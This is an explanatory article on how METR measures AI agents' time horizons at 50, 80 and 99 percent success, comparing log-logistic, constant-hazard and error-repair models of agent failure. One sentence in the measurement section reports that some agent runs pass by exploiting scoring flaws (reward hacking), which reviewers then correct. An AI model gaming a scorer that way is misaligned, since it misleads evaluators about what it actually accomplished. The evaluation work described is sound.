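# Success-rate thresholds and failure-rate models for AI agents on long tasks

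## What a time horizon is and why it needs a success rate

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line and a web browser, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Its time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) compared the success of AI models with the time people needed for the same work.

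An agent has a different time horizon for each success rate, and these horizons can differ widely. On METR's corrected figures of March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, has an 80 percent horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, also gives the 12-hour figure. Someone who accepts a 50 percent success rate can therefore say that the agent handles a day and a half of work, while someone who needs 80 percent can claim only a little over an hour. Both claims are correct and are based on the same runs. The 99 percent horizon would be shorter still, but METR has too few tasks to measure by how much.

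People can easily leave out the success rate when they repeat such figures. After METR updated its measurements in November 2026, Faisal (2026) wrote near the start of *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that frontier models can now complete tasks that take a human expert about a full working week. That sentence doesn't give a success rate. If the week means a 40-hour horizon at 50 percent success, and the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons is the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, the same models would have a horizon of about four hours at 80 percent.

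### Milestones that state a duration

The idea of describing AI progress by task length predates METR's measurements. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t for the task. A one-month AGI, for example, beats most experts who get a month. This definition replaces a yes-or-no question about AGI with a scale in familiar units of time. Kwa and colleagues credit Ngo with the idea of expressing AI capabilities in human time, and METR describes its own measure as similar to t-AGI.

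Ngo's definition specifies t but not the success rate. A system that beats most experts on 60 percent of month-long tasks and produces useless work on the rest counts as a one-month AGI. So does a system that fails on one task in a hundred, though an employer would treat the two very differently. The definition also doesn't address repeated attempts, so an agent that outperforms the experts on a task once could fail the same task on another attempt and still qualify.

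Comparing agents with experts doesn't settle the matter either, because experts also fail. In METR's first study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at tasks of a minute or longer. METR says they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, so the figure is a poor guide to what professionals can do. Still, doing "better than most experts" can require only a low success rate on a hard task but a very high one on a routine task.

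A time horizon closes this gap by including the success rate in its name. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the exact definition. Let p(t) be the probability that an agent succeeds on a random run of a task drawn at random from those in a stated collection that take humans time t. The graph of p(t) against t is the agent's success curve. If p(t) always falls as t grows, then for any success rate q there is at most one length at which p(t) = q, and that length is the horizon at q. For Claude Opus 4.6, p(12 hours) is about 0.5 and p(70 minutes) is about 0.8, so T50 is 12 hours and T80 is 70 minutes. A milestone such as "AI can do month-long tasks" gives a task length, which is 167 working hours by METR's convention, but no success rate.

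A time horizon also depends on the collection of tasks used to measure it. Ngo had most cognitive tasks in mind, while METR's tasks are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to other fields, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. A milestone stated as a duration therefore needs to specify the kind of task as well as the success rate.

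### How METR measures

METR's first task suite, TH1.0, had 170 tasks from three collections. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that all count as eight hours long. METR wrote the other 66, the Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), so that it could also measure models from before 2023. Each SWAA task is a single step that takes a person 1 to 30 seconds.

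In the suite, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes. Making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours.

TH1.1, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks. METR (2026) added 73 from HCAST, removed 15, and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The latest suite, TH2, dates from November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer tasks than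 the original suite had, and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. That judgment could not have been automated, whereas the familiar horizon figures come from tasks that a program can score as successes or failures.

METR measures a task's human time by hiring professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity and timing them as they do it. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Each task usually gets about four human attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which reduces the effect of a single very slow attempt compared with an ordinary average. Using the ordinary average would make task lengths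 about 25 percent higher.

The people timed are new to the project, so they take longer than someone who knows the code. On a small set of fixes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the engineers who maintained it, and the agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times, not the maintainers'. If those ratios held for other tasks, a 12-hour task would take someone who knew the code between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore compares the person timed to a new hire or a freelancer.

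Human times are also less certain than figures in hours and minutes suggest, and they are least certain at the lengths where the milestones fall. For 29 percent of the TH1.1 tasks, the time is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. This is one reason Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 literally, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours on TH1.1 unreliable.

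METR leaves out failed human attempts, although a task that someone gives up on after five hours probably takes longer than five hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included these attempts, which raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A 12-hour horizon would become 15 to 18 hours. This correction is small compared with the tenfold gap between the 50 and 80 percent horizons.

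Each agent attempts every task several times, about eight in the first study and six in METR's later practice. A run continues until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or on the amount of text it may process. A scorer then marks the run as a pass or a fail. If a task produces a score rather than a right answer, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For RE-Bench, this is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs that passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) and correct the result. METR then fits a curve to the passes and fails and reads the horizons off it.

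METR describes the 50 percent horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50 percent success rate. Because the horizon is measured in human hours, it does not show how long an agent runs on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write in one go what a programmer would build up in stages. A task that takes a person 12 hours might take an agent an hour or two. Conversely, an agent that runs unattended for a whole day may have spent it on something a person would finish in a morning.

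"Serial" also means that many short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A thousand people could each take one and finish within the hour. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. So if an agent's "month of work" consisted of 167 unconnected one-hour jobs, it is evidence about one-hour tasks.

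### Success as survival

Since long tasks are connected in this way, we can think of an agent as running some risk of ruining the task at every stage. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event, such as a patient's death or a machine's breakdown. Here the event is a failure from which the agent does not recover, and an agent that completes the task counts as having survived.

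In a hypothetical example, an AI agent makes 100 attempts at a task that takes a human four hours, and an observer can mark the point in the work at which each attempt fails beyond recovery.

| Human time covered | Attempts still sound | Failures in the next hour of work | Hazard over that hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 100 | 20 | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| 1 hour | 80 | 20 | 20 of 80 = 25% |
| 2 hours | 60 | 20 | 20 of 60 = 33% |
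| 3 hours | 40 | 20 | 20 of 40 = 50% |
| 4 hours | 20 | | |

Dividing the second column by the 100 attempts that started gives the survival curve S(t), the probability that an attempt has not failed after t hours of work. It falls from 1 to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The last column shows the hazard, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch given no failure so far. The hazard climbs from 20 to 50 percent because 20 attempts fail every hour while the number remaining shrinks.

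Either column can be calculated from the other. The chance of surviving all four hours is the product of the chances of surviving each one, or 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.67 × 0.50 = 0.20. As the stretches become very short, the hazard becomes a rate, h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), which is how steeply the survival curve falls at t divided by its height there. The survival probability is then S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the total hazard up to t.

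If S(t) also gave the success rate on tasks of length t, horizons could be read from the table. The 80 percent horizon would be one hour, and the 50 percent horizon would be two and a half hours, halfway between the rows for 60 and 40 attempts. The gap between the two horizons depends only on the hazard between them, so a model of the hazard can convert the horizon at one success rate into the horizon at another.

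METR does not observe when an agent fails. The scorer judges the run only once, at the end, so an agent that misread the instructions at the outset and one that spoiled a nearly finished program get the same score. The time t is human time, which stands in for the amount of work in a task. It does not correspond to a moment in the agent's run, because an agent may take a different route from a person's and nothing marks the point at which it has done "two hours' worth" of work.

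METR can observe how often agents pass tasks that take one, two or eight hours. Treating those pass rates as a survival curve assumes that the success rate on one-hour tasks equals the chance of getting through the first hour of an eight-hour task. But these are different tasks, and an eight-hour task may be harder from the first minute. Pass rates could fall with task length because each additional hour of work adds a new risk of failure, or because longer tasks more often contain a step that the agent cannot do at all.

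## Fitting the success curve and reading off the 50 and 80 percent horizons

METR can measure a horizon without knowing why pass rates fall as tasks get longer. It only needs a curve that fits the pass rates closely enough to show where they cross 80 and 50 percent. The curve comes from item-response theory, a set of methods educational testers use to place pupils and exam questions on one scale. METR treats agents as the pupils and tasks as the questions, and measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

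### The log-logistic curve

The formula is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and 50 percent means odds of 1. In METR's model, an agent's odds of success on a task of human time t are

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = (T50 / t)^β

When t equals T50, the right-hand side is 1, so the agent succeeds half the time. The slope, β, sets how fast the odds fall as tasks lengthen. Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives the same model in logarithms, with the log of the odds falling in a straight line as the log of human time rises. The resulting success curve is called log-logistic, and it looks like a backward S when human time is on a logarithmic axis.

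To find the horizon at a success rate p, put T_p in place of t and solve for it. Raising both sides to the power 1/β gives T50/T_p = (p/(1 − p))^(1/β), and turning that upside down gives

T_p = T50 × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so T80 = T50 × (1/4)^(1/β). T50 is therefore 4^(1/β) times as long as T80, a ratio that depends only on the slope β. The ratio is 4 when the slope is 1 and 16 when the slope is 0.5.

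For Claude Opus 4.6, T50 is 720 minutes and T80 is about 70 minutes, a ratio of 10.3. The slope is then ln 4 / ln 10.3 = 1.386 / 2.331, or about 0.59. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by 2^−0.59, which is about 0.66, so the odds shrink by a third. Those two numbers, 12 hours and 0.59, fix the whole curve:

| Human time of task | Predicted success rate, Claude Opus 4.6 |
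|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours (a working week) | 33% |
| 167 hours (a working month) | 17% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, since TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. They show how slowly the success rate falls with task length on a curve with this slope. The curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a one-in-six chance of completing a month-long task, so someone who chose a low enough success threshold could claim that the model had already reached the month-long milestone.

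METR fits a separate curve for each agent by maximum likelihood, choosing the T50 and slope that make the observed passes and fails most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups the tasks into about 80 families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

METR estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data and refitting the curve. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the newest models. Cotra reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

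### The measured gap

The first version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported 80 percent horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50 percent horizons. The published ratio has since grown. The slopes below follow from the formula.

| Model | T50 | T80 | T50 / T80 | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 | 0.91 |
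| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours | 42 minutes | about 7 | about 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 1 hour 10 minutes | 10.3 | 0.59 |

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5 when GPT-5 came out. The first three rows come from TH1.0 and the last two from TH1.1, so part of the change could come from the tasks. The models are all from 2025 and early 2026.

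The gap between T50 and T80 has not widened steadily with capability when older models are included. METR's early TH1.1 estimates gave GPT-4 a T50 of 4 minutes and a T80 of 37 seconds, a ratio of about 6.5. Claude 3 Opus had a T50 of 4 minutes and a T80 of 29 seconds, a ratio of about 8. Both models are older and much weaker than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a steady trend would have given them the smallest ratios in the series.

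Faisal, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the models that reached week-long tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal also gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months for the length of task that frontier models complete. If "week-long" means a T50 of 40 hours, T80 would be about four hours using the ratio of T80 to T50 for Claude Opus 4.6, but ten hours using the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

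### Whether the widening is real

The table may show that newer agents manage much longer tasks than their predecessors but have not become reliable as quickly, or the fitting method may exaggerate the gap. Barry tested several ways in which it might, and most of what he found favours the second explanation.

The easiest tasks have the biggest effect on the fit. A log-logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail them. A curve with a T50 of 9 hours and a slope of 1 gives odds of success of 1,080 to 1 on a 30-second task. The published curve for Claude Opus 4.6, which has a slope of 0.59, gives odds of about 76 to 1. Maximum likelihood penalises a curve by the negative log of the probability it gave to each outcome, so a single failure on that task adds 7.0 to the steep curve's penalty and 4.3 to the shallow one's. A failure on a task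 at T50 adds 0.7. A few failures on very short tasks can therefore outweigh a lot of evidence from tasks that take hours, and push the fit towards a shallow curve.

A shallower curve gives lower success rates on short tasks and higher ones on long tasks, which lowers T80 and raises T50. TH1.1 has few long tasks, so the data do little to constrain the curve there.

Barry checked this by counting every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success and fitting the curve again. An agent with that record would be strictly better than the real one, yet its T50 came out at 9 hours instead of 12. Its T80 nearly doubled, to just over 2 hours. The ratio of T50 to T80 fell to about 4.5, close to that of o3, so failures on these short tasks account for most of the apparent widening. Those failures matter to anyone who wants an agent that almost never fails, but they are poor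 evidence of how well it can do day-long tasks.

He then tried other ways of drawing the curve. Some had a thicker tail, so that an occasional failure on an easy task affected the fit less. One capped the success rate at 99.5 percent, one was a Weibull survival curve, and several smoothed the pass rates without any formula. Across recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered T50 by up to 35 percent and raised T80 by up to 100 percent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the largest changes would give a T50 of nearly 8 hours and a T80 of 2 hours 20 minutes, though not necessarily from the same curve.

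Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest, and checking its predictions on the omitted family. A log-logistic curve with a common slope for all models predicted best. He had first tried moving each model's slope part of the way towards the average, and the predictions kept improving as he moved the slopes closer to it. His figures imply a common slope of about 0.84, which makes T50 about 5.2 times T80 for every model. For Claude Opus 4.6, they imply a T50 of about 8 hours 20 minutes and a T80 of about 1 hour 35 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with separate slopes and found that the common slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

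This means that the slope of 0.59 is weak evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 differs in slope from earlier models. It doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope, because when data are scarce, a statistical model that ignores a real difference can predict better than one that estimates it and mostly picks up noise.

METR had also made a mistake that exaggerated the gap. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure included a penalty on the square of the slope, a form of regularization, which statisticians use to keep estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data. The penalty pulled every slope towards zero, which raised T50 for strong models and lowered T80 for nearly all models. In February, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's T50 at 14 hours 30 minutes and its T80 at 1 hour 3 minutes, a ratio of almost 14. Removing the penalty reduced the ratio to 10. The table's 42-minute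 figure for Claude Opus 4.5 predates the correction, so that model's ratio is probably somewhat too large as well.

### Errors in the tasks and their human times

Noise in the human times also flattens the curve. Barry estimates that four in five timed attempts fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and four in five expert guesses fall within a factor of 4. If METR records a three-hour task as taking 20 minutes, agents' failure on it lowers the short end of the curve, while success on a five-hour task recorded as 20 hours raises the long end. The longest recorded times are also the most likely to be too high, because extreme values in noisy data are usually due in part to the noise.

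Because the noise can't be removed directly, Barry added more of it in simulations, measured how the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6 this lowered T50 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raised T80 to 1 hour 16 minutes, making T50 six times T80. The uncertainty is very large, because doubling the noise left T50 unchanged in some simulations and more than doubled it in others. With the common slope, the same correction moved T50 by only 6 percent, to 7 hours 51 minutes, so the two approaches give similar values for T50.

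A systematic error in the human task times would shift both horizons by the same factor. ErnestScribbler calculated that an error as large as the usual spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thinks, T50 and T80 are also 2.3 times as long, and the ratio between them stays the same. Such an error matters for judging whether an agent's horizon has reached a week or a month.

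The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of curve. METR has made about 15 percent of its tasks public, and when Barry left these out, T50 for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a few tasks, the eight-hour machine-learning problems in RE-Bench. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent on one of these problems and from 25 to 100 percent on another. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry treats the scores as legitimate because the model is also good at this kind of optimisation problem elsewhere.

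Barry's corrections mostly lower T50 and raise T80. The most prominent argument in the other direction is Moss's (2026) claim, in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take humans the same time vary in difficulty. The 80 percent horizon, the task length beyond which success drops below 80 percent, can therefore be calculated for a task of typical difficulty or for one picked at random, which might be unusually hard. The random-task horizon is shorter because, at high success rates, hard tasks lower the average by more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's model gives 21 minutes for the typical task and 0.8 minutes for the random one, compared with METR's 15.

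Both sides agree that, for practical purposes, the horizon should describe a task picked at random. METR researchers replied in the comments on the post that their curve already comes close to this, because they fit it to every attempt at every task of a given length, including the hard ones. Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's figures as horizons for typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model, also for random tasks, and got 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models probably disagree because Moss counts errors in the experts' guesses of human time as differences in difficulty, while the statistician relied on tasks that people had actually done. Moss accepted that this could explain the disagreement. The tenfold reduction therefore seems to come largely from noise in the human times, so it is a weak reason to distrust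 an 80 percent horizon of an hour or more.

Overall, the evidence favors a ratio of T50 to T80 of about five or six over ten for Claude Opus 4.6. The same goes for the November figures, so if a T50 of 40 hours is right, a T80 of seven or eight hours is a better guess than four.

### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

All of these fits except the smoothed ones assume that a tenfold increase in human time raises a task's difficulty by the same amount, whether the task is short or long. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models passed it and how often, rather than from its human time. They then fitted a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI.

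The curve is close to a straight line, as METR assumes, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A typical half-hour task in the suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a typical two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Allowing for the flat stretch gave better point estimates than the common-slope model on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with 50 percent horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their horizons moved outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

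An 80 percent horizon that falls in this stretch is hard to estimate precisely. With a slope of 0.84, the odds of success would fall almost tenfold between 2 minutes and 30. If the slope within the stretch is only a tenth of that, an agent that passes 80 percent of two-minute tasks would still pass 76 percent of half-hour tasks. Its T80 would be 2 minutes, while an agent that scored four percentage points higher across the stretch would have a T80 of 30 minutes. The horizon would be fifteen times as long, but users would barely notice the improvement.

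Most of the 80 percent horizons that METR published in 2025 are in this range. The horizon was 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 20 for o3 and 25 for GPT-5. These differences are too small to mean much, and the ratios between the horizons don't mean much either.

Claude Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon, 1 hour 10 minutes, is above the flat stretch, and for the strongest models Nguyen and Fithian's curves nearly coincide with the ordinary one. But an error of about a factor of two would bring the horizon down to the edge of the flat stretch, where a further small drop in the success rate could reduce it to a few minutes. No comparable flat stretch lies just above 70 minutes, so a small rise in the success rate would not increase the horizon as sharply. The 90 percent horizon already has this problem, because the formula puts it at 18 minutes, well inside the range where human time predicts difficulty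 least well.

There may be other flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where Nguyen and Fithian had no data. They see no reason in advance why longer tasks should follow the straight line. The step from a day to a month-long milestone could therefore be much easier or much harder than the formula implies.

### Why METR publishes no 99 percent horizon

The formula gives a horizon for any success rate. At 99 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/99, and the horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 is 12 hours × (1/99)^(1/0.59), or about 19 seconds. With the common slope of 0.84 and its T50 of 8 hours 20 minutes, the horizon is about 2 minutes. The two fits differ by a factor of 1.4 at 50 percent success and more than 6 at 99 percent.

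METR gives this sensitivity to method as one reason for stopping at 80 percent. Measuring a higher threshold, such as 99 percent, would also require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Short tasks are harder to design, and reliable human times for them are harder to get. At 19 seconds, the only tasks in the suite are the 66 single-step ones. If one of those were broken, so that no agent could pass it, a perfect agent would score 65 out of 66, or 98.5 percent, and would have no measured 99 percent horizon.

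The number of tasks needed depends on how small a difference one wants to detect. By a standard sample-size calculation, telling a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 2 percent takes about 1,000 tasks, and TH1.1 has only 228. Rival curves also differ at still higher success rates, where telling them apart could take more than 10,000 or even 20,000 tasks. Distinguishing one failure in 1,000 from one in 2,000, for example, takes about 20,000. The tasks would have to be largely unrelated, and running each one several times would not help much, because an agent tends to pass or fail the same task every time.

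METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at similar rates. That is a reasonable guess about how fast a 99 percent horizon would grow, but determining whether that horizon is now 19 seconds or 2 minutes requires an assumption about how agents fail.

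## Converting between success rates with a constant failure rate

The simplest assumption about how agents fail is that the risk of failure is the same at every point in a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) builds a model on this assumption. If it holds, an agent's 50 percent horizon determines its horizon at every other success rate, including the 99 percent horizon, which METR cannot measure.

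### From steps to a half-life

Suppose a task has n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability q, and one wrong step ruins the task. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the task with probability q^n. At 99 percent per step, it completes 90 percent of ten-step tasks, 50 percent of 69-step tasks and 37 percent of 100-step tasks.

Setting q^n equal to a chosen success rate p, where q is the step accuracy, and solving for n gives a horizon in steps, n = ln(p)/ln(q). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that small gains in step accuracy can greatly lengthen the horizon. Raising q from 99 to 99.9 percent would barely change scores on a benchmark of short tasks, but it lengthens the 50 percent horizon from 69 steps to 693.

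Nobody knows how many steps METR's tasks contain, so Ord works in human time. If each step takes a person d minutes, a task of human time t has t/d steps and the agent completes it with probability q^(t/d). This equals one half when t is T50, so q^(1/d) must equal 2^(−1/T50). Substituting gives the survival curve

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

The chance of success depends on the total length of the work, not on how it is divided into steps. An agent is as likely to complete one 60-minute task as to complete all six of a series of ten-minute tasks. This chance falls with length along the same curve as radioactive decay, which is why Ord calls T50 the agent's half-life. The hazard rate is ln(2)/T50. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a T50 of 12 hours, that is about 5.8 percent per hour of human time, or roughly one chance in 1,000 of failing in each minute.

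To convert between success rates, set S(T_p) equal to p and take logarithms:

T_p / T50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The last column below applies this to a T50 of 40 hours, which is one reading of the week-long tasks reported in November 2026.

| Success rate | T_p / T50 | As a fraction | Horizon if T50 is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 0.322 | about 1/3 | 12 hours 53 minutes |
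| 90% | 0.152 | about 1/7 | 6 hours 5 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 1/69 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1/693 | 3 and a half minutes |

At high success rates, the horizon is almost exactly proportional to the acceptable failure rate, so each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) divides the horizon by about ten.

If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, because the agent has to get through two stretches of the original length without failing. An agent that completes 80 percent of one-hour tasks completes 64 percent of two-hour tasks and 41 percent of four-hour tasks.

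The model's survival curve is also the only one that is memoryless, meaning that an agent's chance of failing in the next hour doesn't depend on how much it has already done. If an agent with a 12-hour half-life is still on track 36 hours into a 48-hour task, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing, the same as if it were starting a new 12-hour task.

### Ord's evidence

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's plots for six agents. On these plots, the exponential curves look like a backward S, as METR's log-logistic curves do. They fit some agents better than METR's curves and others worse. Judging by eye, Ord found the overall fit about equal, and he called for a formal statistical comparison.

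Ord preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve, with one parameter instead of the log-logistic's two. A curve with an adjustable slope can fit almost any pair of T50 and T80 values, but the exponential requires T50 to be 3.1 times T80 for every agent, so even a rough match is some evidence for it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts a T80 of 19 minutes, well within the error of METR's estimate of 15 minutes. Ord offered the constant failure rate as a first approximation for others to improve on, and he later abandoned it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

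### What the model would explain

Under the constant-hazard model, a 16-hour task is like two eight-hour tasks in a row, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task has a 25 percent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Under the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete 63 percent of eight-hour tasks, 40 percent of 16-hour tasks and 10 percent of 40-hour tasks.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests another explanation, that a longer task is harder mainly because its hardest step is likely to be harder. In his toy model, the task gets a number of random values proportional to its length, the agent gets a number proportional to its ability, and the agent succeeds if it has the highest value. Every value is equally likely to be the highest, so the odds of success are the agent's number of values divided by the task's, which gives METR's log-logistic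 curve with a slope of exactly 1.

Hilton's model also has only one free parameter per agent. Doubling a task's length halves the odds of success, which corresponds to a slope of 1. When he ran METR's code on its first set of results, the slopes for 14 AI models fell between 0.71 and 1.13, and he expected noise in the human times to pull them a little below 1. In his model, an agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks completes a third of 24-hour tasks, compared with a quarter in Ord's. Both models predict the trouble with two-day tasks, so it doesn't show that the hazard is constant.

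Ord's model would also explain why horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. In METR's first study, T50 doubled every 212 days and T80 every 213. If the hazard is constant, halving it doubles every horizon. But any success curve that stretches along the time axis without changing shape gives the same result, including a log-logistic curve with a fixed slope. Ord makes this general point in the version of the paper on Forethought's website, although he words it as dividing the hazard by some factor multiplies every horizon by that factor, which is exact only when the hazard is constant. Equal doubling times are therefore weak evidence for his model.

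### Whether every step is necessary and failures are independent

Under the formula q^n, an error at any step ruins the task. But real tasks often allow several correct plans, as Sinha and colleagues note, and many errors have no consequences. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that only 5 to 10 percent of the words and word fragments in a long text depend on distant context, and that these determine whether the whole text is correct.

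The shape of the curve depends on how the number of decisive steps grows with task length. If a tenth of the steps are always decisive, success still falls exponentially, but more slowly. If each doubling of length adds the same number of decisive steps, success falls more slowly than an exponential. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 64 percent of two-hour tasks would then succeed on 51 percent of four-hour tasks, rather than the 41 percent that an exponential would give. Arbuzov and colleagues think that decisive steps do grow more slowly than length, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured the quantities in their model together on a single benchmark.

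Sinha and colleagues directly tested whether errors on different turns are independent. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers, then supplied one word per turn and asked for a running total. The models had the plan and the knowledge they needed, so any failure was in execution. The researchers then planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and larger models were no less susceptible. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

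In a strict version of Ord's model, this effect wouldn't matter, because the first error ruins the task. It matters if agents survive small errors but then become more likely to make a fatal one, because the hazard would then rise during a task. The result for reasoning models suggests that the effect could be small in current agents, though that result comes from adding up numbers, which is very different from debugging a program.

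Whether linked errors make long tasks harder depends on what is held fixed. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect success to fall faster than the formula predicts because a confused agent tends to stay confused. But suppose an agent averages one error per 100 steps. If its errors are independent, it gets through 37 percent of 100-step tasks without an error. If the same number of errors came in bursts of ten, about 90 percent of the runs would contain none.

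### Whether agents can repair their errors

LeCun was arguing that small errors doom long outputs before METR published its measurements. He had made the argument in talks since 2023 and repeated it at Harvard in *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024). A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an n-token answer is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun concluded that such models "are doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

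At an error rate e of 1 percent per token, half of all answers would have gone wrong by the 69th token, which is only a few sentences in. This half-life is about ln(2)/e, so it grows as e shrinks, and the formula sets no fixed limit on length. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time has an effective e of about seven in a million.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts LeCun's algebra but questions the assumption that a model can never recover from an error. For example, if a program checks each step of a proof, the model can discard a bad step and try again. According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun called independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether models might correct themselves.

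Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use a small illustrative model to show how much repair could matter. At each step, a sound run has a 3 percent chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance of failing permanently. About 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, and about 60 percent survive if it has a 25 percent chance per step of repairing an error. These numbers don't come from real agents.

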